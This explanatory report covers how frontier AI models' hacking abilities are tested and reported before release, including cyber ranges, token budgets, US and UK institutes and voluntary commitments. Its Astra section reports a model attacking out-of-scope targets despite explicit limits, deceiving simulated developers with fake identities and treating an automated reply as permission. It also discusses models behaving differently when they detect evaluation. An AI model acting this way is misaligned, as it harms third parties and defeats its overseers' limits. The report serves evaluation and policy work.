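# Reporting the cyber capabilities of frontier AI models before release: government and industry frameworks

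## What a cyber-capability evaluation measures and what a report on one contains

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these models to do many tasks, including programming, and a model that programs well can also find weaknesses in software and use them to break into computers. Governments and developers have therefore created rules, agreements and company policies for testing a new model's hacking ability before release and reporting the results.

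A cyber-capability evaluation measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software or attack a network. It is a pre-deployment evaluation if it takes place before the developer offers the model to outside users, whether the public or a few selected partners. The developer or an external evaluator may run it. An external evaluator may be a private firm or a government body such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models by agreement with the companies that make them.

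A language model on its own only produces text. To test its hacking ability, evaluators connect it to a scaffold, software that lets the model run commands on a computer, read the output and try again. Evaluators count the model's work in tokens, the short chunks of text it reads and writes, and usually limit how many it may use.

### The kinds of test

The most common test is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), which comes from hacking competitions. The evaluator hides a string of characters, the flag, in a deliberately flawed system, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the string. Scoring is automatic, and evaluators can grade the tasks by difficulty, from beginner to expert. A high score is good evidence of particular skills, such as taking apart a compiled program or breaking weak encryption, but weaker evidence that a model could carry out a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing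 Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, points out that a CTF gives the model an explicit objective, which a real intruder has to work out alone, and that the model may have seen the published solution during training. CTF benchmarks can also become too easy. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed every task in the widely used benchmark Cybench, so Cybench can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model.

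Evaluators can also replace artificial puzzles with software that people actually use, and ask the model to find a flaw and sometimes to write an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to gain access or control. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), prepared for a US House subcommittee, lists several results of this kind. Researchers at Berkeley, using models from the first half of 2025, found 15 zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's maintainers do not yet know about) in open-source projects, and Google's Big Sleep agent found roughly 20 that summer. These targets were realistic, but the counts are hard to interpret. No one knows how many flaws a program contains, so no one can tell what share the model found, and a trivial bug adds as much to the count as a serious one. An attacker who has found a flaw also still needs a working exploit, a reachable machine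 that runs the program, and something to do once inside.

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers on which the model attempts a multi-step attack. Experts build UK AISI's ranges, arranging hosts, services and vulnerabilities into a chain that starts just after an intruder has gained access to the network. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A range tests whether a model can follow a plan through a long operation and recover from mistakes, which a CTF barely tests. Evaluators also count completed steps, so they can distinguish a model that stalls at the start from one that stalls near the end.

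The usual objection to ranges is that they are too easy. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledged in April 2026 that the ranges of that time had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalise models for setting off alarms. They also had a planted route for models to find. The institute's later range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route, and two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). This answers the objection that models can only follow a route the designers planted. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limitations from the technical report: no security team was responding, the network was small and had no cloud services, and a misconfigured router let the models reach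 protected systems sooner than the designers intended. An official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

Evaluations can also understate what a model can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that UK AISI called its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools, more computing power or a human steering the model could have improved the result. Nobody has measured how much the absence of defenders improves a model's results or how much a basic set-up worsens them. A range result cannot be turned into a probability that a real company would be breached.

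All these tests measure the model working alone. An uplift study measures how much more people can do with the model than without it. Researchers typically assign participants at random to two groups, give one the model and the other only existing resources such as a search engine, and compare how far each group gets. This directly tests whether a model makes a novice dangerous. It matters for reporting because, as the Frontier Model Forum observes, almost all the companies' capability thresholds (levels of ability at which extra precautions apply) refer to uplift. But these studies need recruits and time, and volunteers are imperfect stand-ins for criminals with money at stake.

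Evaluators often have to infer uplift from what a model does alone. A model that can carry out a whole attack unaided gives that ability to a novice with unrestricted access to it. Failing alone is weaker evidence that a model gives no uplift, because a model that gets stuck at the twelfth step may need only a hint from a moderately skilled person to finish.

Developers also use question-and-answer benchmarks and red-teaming, in which security experts probe the model by hand. The Forum advises combining several kinds of evidence, since a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It says the right combination is still unclear.

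### The choices that change a score

Two competent evaluators can test the same model on the same tasks and get very different scores. The most obvious reason is that one may test with safeguards on and the other with them off. Safeguards are the refusal training, classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), monitoring and access limits meant to stop misuse. Testing without them measures what the model can do, while testing with them measures how well they hold up. If a model scores low with safeguards on, it may have been unable to do the task or may have refused it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test before any safety measures are in place, after adding them, and again as close to deployment as possible.

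Results also depend on the scaffold. Evaluators differ in which hacking tools they supply, how they word the instructions, and whether they let the model summarise its earlier work when it runs short of memory. The Forum notes that the lack of a standard makes different developers' results hard to compare.

The effect of computing budget is the best studied, and it is large. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the 80% time horizon of models. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models on the institute's narrow cyber tasks, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. No model the institute tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. The longest tasks need the most tokens, so a tight limit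 keeps models from finishing the tasks that matter most for judging risk.

Even 50 million tokens may not be enough. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models up to that many tokens on each of 71 CTF tasks, and all ten models' scores were still rising at the cap. Such scores are only lower bounds on what the models can do, so McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish performance as a curve against compute, with the rules of the test stated beside it. The low end of the curve is also useful because it indicates what an attacker with little money could do.

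In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing firm Irregular, an average run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Evaluations become expensive when they run many tasks many times. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. Defenders can use this figure directly. It is high when the token budget is too small for the model to finish anything, falls as more attempts succeed, and should rise again once extra tokens only prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

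The number of tries can mean how many answers the model may submit within one attempt, or how many times it may start the whole task from scratch. If the model may submit several answers, the evaluator may or may not tell it whether each is right. In the cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the model learned whether it had succeeded, but not how close it had come.

Lastly, a model changes during training, and an evaluator working before release often receives an early checkpoint, a version saved partway through. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that one checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also solved a second range that the earlier one had not solved. If a report gives only the model's commercial name, readers cannot tell which version the evaluator tested.

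### Three successes in ten

The result of 3 in 10 is only a rough estimate of the model's success rate. Suppose that each attempt is independent and has the same unknown chance of success. Ten attempts would produce three or more successes only 2.5% of the time if that chance were about 7%, and three or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were about 65%. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 7% to 65%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the rate would again be 30%, but the interval would run from about 21% to 40%. Readers therefore need the number of attempts as well as the percentage to judge how precise the estimate is.

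The newer checkpoint's six successes in ten attempts give an interval of roughly 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for three in ten. Two equally able versions, each with an even chance of success per attempt, would differ by three or more successes in either direction in about a quarter of such comparisons. The case that the newer checkpoint was stronger therefore rests more on its result on the second cyber range than on the increase from 3 to 6. Even a perfect record leaves the true success rate uncertain. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, which is compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%.

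How much the uncertainty matters depends on the attacker. Someone who can try ten times without being noticed needs only one success. The chance of getting at least one is about 50% if the true success rate is at the bottom of the first interval, and 97% if it is 30%. The success rate for a single attempt matters far more against a network whose defenders respond to the first failure. The interval covers only chance variation, not the effects of a small token budget or of running all ten attempts on one simulated network.

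A usable report has to give the model version, the state of the model's safeguards, the tools available to it, the token and time limits, and the number of attempts and successes. UK AISI gave run counts and token budgets for Mythos Preview. Evaluators do not yet report these details consistently, as UK AISI complained in its work with Irregular.

### Testing, reporting, publishing and permission

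Testing a model, reporting the results, publishing them and getting permission to release the model are legally and practically separate acts, though public discussion tends to conflate them. Reporting means sending the test results to a government, perhaps in confidence, while publishing means making them public. If a release requires permission, someone else has the power to stop it, and the developer must wait for approval.

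A company can test a model and keep the result to itself, or send the result to an agency that never makes it public. It can also publish a system card, the document that describes a model's evaluations and safeguards, without asking permission to release the model. A test by a government institute is not an approval if the institute has no power to block the release. Meserole described the channels between many developers and the US government, including the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, as voluntary. He also asked for clear guidance on when information that companies volunteer to agencies might become public, since a company that fears disclosure has a reason to volunteer less.

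That fear is no doubt partly commercial, but the better reason cyber results are hard to publish in full is that the skill is dual-use. Finding a vulnerability takes the same work whether the finder means to patch it or exploit it. UK AISI had frontier models examine the security of one of its own platforms, and one model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data, for under £150 in tokens. The institute's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed it. An intruder could have used the same output to attack the platform.

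A full account of a test can thus include unpatched flaws, working exploits and methods that others could copy. Publishing the tasks also spoils them for testing later models, which may train on the answers. These are weak reasons to withhold the facts listed above, such as the number of attempts and the token limit. An attacker learns little from those facts, and outsiders need them to judge the claim.

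### What "before release" can mean

Access to a model usually widens in stages, although "before release" suggests a single date. The developer's own staff may use the model for weeks, on real code and with real tools, before anyone outside does. Trusted partner organisations may then get early or less restricted access, usually to find and fix flaws in their own systems, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. The public gets access later, often with tighter safeguards, and sometimes never gets the version the partners had.

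When a duty to test or report "before release" applies therefore depends on which of these stages counts as release. If only public launch counts, dozens of companies could be using a model before any report is due. If first use by anyone outside the developer counts, the report is due earlier but may describe a checkpoint that the developer later changes. If internal use counts, the duty would cover the period when safeguards may be lightest, but the developer would have to report on a model it may never sell.

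## The first US reporting rule and the international commitments, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, four early texts shaped what frontier developers were expected to report to governments and the public before releasing a model. Three were voluntary. The fourth, a US executive order, required companies to give the US government the results of tests of their models' hacking abilities, but it lasted less than fifteen months. The voluntary texts lasted longer, and the later ones were based heavily on the first.

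### The White House commitments of July 2023

The first text was a set of promises that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to President Biden's administration, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the US privacy group EPIC.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments by AI companies. Under the first, the companies agreed to red-team new models for all major public releases, using both staff and outside experts. They promised to examine several areas closely, including cyber capabilities, meaning how a system could help with "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use". The same clause says that these capabilities can also help defenders and might be appropriate to include in a system. The commitment therefore did not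 require a company that found such capabilities in its model to remove them or delay the release.

The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new public release, covering their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. But each company decided for itself what it could responsibly disclose about dangerous capabilities. The companies agreed only to "work toward" sharing information about these capabilities with governments, without specifying an agency to receive it.

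The promise to report took effect only at public launch, and its scope was ambiguous. The commitments applied to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. This could mean the frontier as of July 2023, which would cover every frontier model since, or the best model at the time of each launch, which would exclude any new model that did not surpass it. The Associated Press, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

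The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. It is unclear whose regulations count, so a company could argue that a European or Californian law has since replaced the promises.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Its reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models".

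The order defines such a model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and works across many contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. One of the order's three examples is a model "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards, such as training to refuse hacking requests.

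Companies had to report their training activities, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for those tests within 270 days. Until it did, each company had to include the results of any red-teaming it had done on "the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits". Neither the White House commitments nor the later international texts contain a comparable requirement to report cyber results specifically.

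The demand covered only tests that a company had already chosen to run, so a developer that never tested its model for hacking ability had nothing to send. The reporting provision also did not let Commerce stop a release if the results were alarming. In the terms of the previous section, it created a duty to report, but no duty to test or publish and no requirement to get permission.

### Computing power as the trigger

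The order was meant to reach companies while they were still planning a model, before anyone could measure its hacking ability, so it used computing power as a stand-in. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if the machines sat in one data centre, had fast enough links between them and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations, but real training runs fall short of the theoretical maximum and take longer.

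A company can estimate the computing power for a training run in advance, and the government can check the figure against the hardware. But training computing power is a poor measure of cyber risk. Two models trained with the same amount may differ greatly in how much code they learned from and how well they use hacking tools. The threshold also doesn't count the computing power a model uses while working on a task, which made a large difference in UK AISI's later tests. The interim rule would not have covered a capable hacking model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if the model matched the order's own description of a cyber danger.

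The order applied the same proxy to cloud computing. Commerce was to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model with potential for use in malicious cyber activity. The interim test was again 10^26 operations, together with the size of the cluster, so deciding whether a model qualified would not have required a hacking test.

### The proposed Commerce rule

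The department's Bureau of Industry and Security first used the order's authority on 26 January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at that time. The threshold for models was higher than the computing power used to train all or virtually all models then in use, so the rule would apply mainly to future models.

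Under the proposal, a company would have notified the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct any incomplete answers, and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company that had filed a notification and then had nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

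The bureau's questions had to cover red-team results, among other subjects. The rule's introduction repeated the order's reference to software vulnerabilities and exploits, but the regulation itself mentioned only "relevant AI red-team testing". How much a company had to disclose about hacking would have depended on the questions officials sent.

Notices were due each calendar quarter, regardless of when a company released a model. If a company had finished its tests and launched a model just after the 15 October deadline, its next notice would have been due on 15 January. It would then have had 30 days to answer the government's questions after receiving them. Officials could therefore have received the test results in mid-February, four months after the model's release. They would have known from earlier notices that the model was coming, but might not have known its capabilities.

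The bureau had to explain why a law about industrial supply covered AI reporting. It argued that military suppliers would need these models, that the models had to be reliable and secure enough for defence work, and that the country had to prepare for adversaries who might use them. Only the argument about adversaries gives a strong reason to collect hacking test results, and it is the least related to the ordinary work of surveying suppliers.

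Because the rule relied on the Act, the reports also stayed secret. The Act forbids the government from publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. Secrecy would have protected sensitive details but also kept outside researchers from checking the tests.

The bureau took comments until 11 October 2024. AGORA's policy archive entry, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November. On 20 January 2025, President Trump rescinded the order that the quarterly reporting system was meant to carry out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The survey of January 2024 appears to be the only round of reports that the bureau collected from AI developers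 under that order. The Research Service notes that some of the rescinded order's tasks resemble those in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which relies on voluntary cooperation.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen original signatories, including all seven companies from the White House announcement. The other nine were Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai, which brought in developers from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The UK government's page of the same title (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

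Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how the company chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model. The White House commitments contained no promise to hold a model back.

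Under the Seoul commitments, companies chose their own thresholds. They could define them by a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the strength of the safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model. The text did not require a threshold for hacking, so a company could have met the terms with a framework that left out offensive cyber capability. It mentions cybersecurity only as protection for model weights, and its general promise to red-team refers to "severe and novel threats" without naming any.

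Signatories must tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should, "as appropriate", give trusted parties, including their home governments, the more detailed information that they withhold from the public. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models. The commitments set no deadline for telling a government about a particular model, do not list the results to be shared, and include no penalty for failing to report.

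*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed frameworks that twelve developers had published after the Seoul summit. That number gives some idea of how many companies delivered, since there were sixteen original signatories and more organisations had signed later. The quality was low, with a median score of about 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%. Vague wording often made it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. A company could score poorly without breaking its promise, because the Seoul text left so much to the signatories.

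The signatories of the Seoul text also affirmed a set of "current best practices" that repeats the main items on the White House list in nearly the same order, including red-teaming, information sharing and public reports on what a model can do. The Seoul text omits the list's specific reference to cyber testing.

### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7 governments drew up the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Its cyber clause is almost a copy of the White House one, including the remark about useful defensive applications. Under the code, developers should test their systems at several points, particularly before deployment, and give attention to offensive cyber capabilities as appropriate. They should also publish red-teaming results for significant new releases and, where appropriate,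 share evaluation reports with public authorities. Of the voluntary texts, the code comes closest to calling for cyber results, but it doesn't require developers to include them in the published report.

At the G7's request, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, designed a questionnaire on how organisations follow the code. It launched the scheme on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Brookings, a US think tank, counted 39 questions in the first version. The questions concern an organisation's practices rather than any one model. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* requires a developer to describe how it tests systems and which kinds of results it makes public, but not to give the results. The cybersecurity questions concern how the developer protects its own systems.

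The second version, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, comes a little closer to covering cyber capabilities. Organisations can tick a box if they apply extra safety measures at dangerous capability thresholds, with cyberattacks among the examples. They are also asked how they define thresholds for severe risks, with a footnote referring to the Seoul commitments, and can indicate whether a national AI safety or security institute takes part in their testing. A developer can answer all of these questions truthfully without reporting its latest model's results on any hacking task.

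The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires participants to file at least once a year and answer every question. The OECD checks that the organisation is eligible, the answers are complete and the links work, but it does not verify the substance of the answers. It publishes each report in full and tells participants to leave out confidential material. An organisation that files late or gives inaccurate information may lose its place on the OECD's list of participants.

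The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. Only five of the sixteen original Seoul signatories filed that year: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) confirms Google's participation. Another 35 reports followed in October and November 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed again, and Cohere filed for the first time. The filers also included the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school, so the increase is weak evidence about frontier models. Anthropic's two reports appeared on 15 April 2025 and 2 October 2026. The company announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability drew much attention, almost a year after the first report and about six months before the second.

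## Pre-release testing by the US and UK government institutes

US officials lost the power to demand test results under Executive Order 14110 when President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, but they could still test new models with developers' agreement. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute under President Biden to do this. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by autumn 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, dates from 2023 and also works by agreement. Neither body can block a release or force a company to hand over a model. They differ most in how much they tell the public.

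### The agreements

The US institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

CAISI outlined the terms in its May announcement. Government evaluators can test a model before and after its release. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Some testing can take place in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies may join the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models.

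It is hard to tell from that total how much cyber testing CAISI had done before releases, because the figure includes work done after release and CAISI did not say how many evaluations covered hacking. The announcement also gave no minimum period for testing before launch and did not explain what a developer must do about a bad result, referring only to "voluntary product improvements". A company could hand over a model a few days before launch, receive an alarming result and release the model anyway without breaking any term that CAISI made public.

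By 11 May the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they completed an executive order on AI, according to unnamed people cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal report syndicated by Hindustan Times. Neither outlet reported that the agreements had ended.

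UK AISI began testing models before release between October 2023 and February 2024, according to its list of publications. In April 2024 it agreed with the US institute to test models jointly and share access to them. UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". It expanded its work with Google DeepMind under a research memorandum in December 2025. On the same day as CAISI's agreements, it announced a partnership with Microsoft to test high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

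The British institute's access may depend on the US government as well as on the companies. In October 2026, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that UK AISI had "once again" received major US models before their release, which implies that its access had been interrupted. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that the institute was evaluating the latest models at the time, after work with leading developers and the US government. Neither article explains what that work involved or whether US officials had delayed access.

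### UK AISI's results on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Until 2026, UK AISI seldom published a full evaluation of a single model. Its blog lists two from 2024, both joint pre-deployment evaluations with the US institute, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By the end of 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems and published an overall report on trends. In April 2026, it began publishing detailed cyber reports on named models, starting with Claude Mythos Preview.

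AISI first gave Mythos Preview capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks at several levels of difficulty. The model succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. AISI averaged results on those tasks over five runs, with a limit of 50 million tokens.

The harder test was The Last Ones, the 32-step range described earlier, which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts by surveying the network and must eventually take control of all of it. The institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so, and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, was next best with an average of 16.

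Mythos Preview took roughly 220 steps across all ten attempts. Its three complete runs account for 96 of these, so the seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18 steps each, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average. Much of Mythos Preview's lead in average steps therefore came from the few runs in which it got past the middle of the attack and kept going.

The model failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial systems. It got stuck in the office IT section of the network, so the failure is poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

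In May the institute reported that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, had also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed that range before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones, finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts.

In the same report, AISI tried to measure the pace of progress using its narrower tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare old and new models. In November 2025 it had estimated that the 80% time horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI said it could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

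The estimate for these newest models is the least certain because the test had too few hard tasks. Only six tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The institute had also timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The pre-Mythos doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out, so the trend did not depend on a single result. However, that check does not indicate how the models would have done on tasks lasting several days.

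### The Astra tests

UK AISI's September report on GPT-6 Astra describes a test of whether the model would stay within the limits of its assignment. The institute ran the test before OpenAI's public release, in a simulation that touched no live systems, with the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks switched off. It looked for supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, against targets outside the permitted scope.

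GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also used fake identities to deceive simulated developers. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

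The model might have exceeded its limits because the instructions were unclear, so the institute repeated the test with instructions that explicitly confined it to a list of local systems. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack against targets on the simulated internet. This is stronger evidence that the model would exceed clear limits than the 29.2% figure, which came from the less explicit instructions.

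UK AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation of the test. The model may have behaved differently because it detected signs that the environment was artificial. It might overstep its limits more often than in a real network if it detected that no one could be harmed, or less often if it detected that it was being evaluated. The rate in simulation is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate in real use. The test does reveal a risk that a capability score would miss, since two models with equal hacking ability may differ greatly in how often they attack something they shouldn't.

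The institute returned to testing capability in December with Zero Energy, the hardened range that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved in every completed run. It built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

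According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the Zero Energy range took five months to build, and UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The institute therefore needs money and staff to keep building harder ranges.

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release but published its findings about two weeks after OpenAI put the model on the market, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. The institute gave the findings to the prime minister before publishing them. OpenAI said that customers got a version with stricter safeguards than the one the institute tested. The findings could still help organisations defend themselves against such models. The National Cyber Security Centre advised these organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

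Tests of closed models also give some warning of what will later be available without a company's safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months on its cyber tests. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Defenders may therefore have only a few months to prepare after a closed model shows a dangerous capability in testing.

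UK AISI's testing methods carry risks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI usually tests for misuse with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled, and in one evaluation AI agents acted against real people and organisations.

### What CAISI published

CAISI has published much less about American models. Besides the joint reports of 2024, its public evaluations include those of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, on cyber, programming, science and mathematics. It found the model to be the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics.

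In June 2026 Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. The halt was to last while the administration carried out a new executive order, under which the National Security Agency would run a classified cyber benchmark. The newspaper described the instruction as part of the White House's response to growing national security concerns, but its sources also described a dispute over control of testing. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say. These officials also resented an order that seemed to give another group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had urged officials to preserve CAISI's role. According to a Hindustan Times report, a White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

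The halt was only partial, as CAISI and UK AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, on 23 July (CAISI, 2026). Moonshot had launched the model a week earlier and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The timing mattered because a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

The two institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks built around known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches on the way from a flaw to a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached that stage in 20 tasks on average.

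On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the range in 1 of 10 attempts. Four closed models had solved it by then, the best in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. The most worrying finding was that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. The American models were tested without safeguards, but their public versions have them on.

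The Kimi K3 report weakens the case for a blanket halt on national security grounds, since it gave scores, token limits and numbers of attempts without revealing how to attack anything. UK AISI publishes the same sort of information about American models. Because CAISI now publishes little, Americans who want independent government results on American models depend heavily on UK AISI.

In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing. In November, the administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

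### The dispute over CAISI's independence

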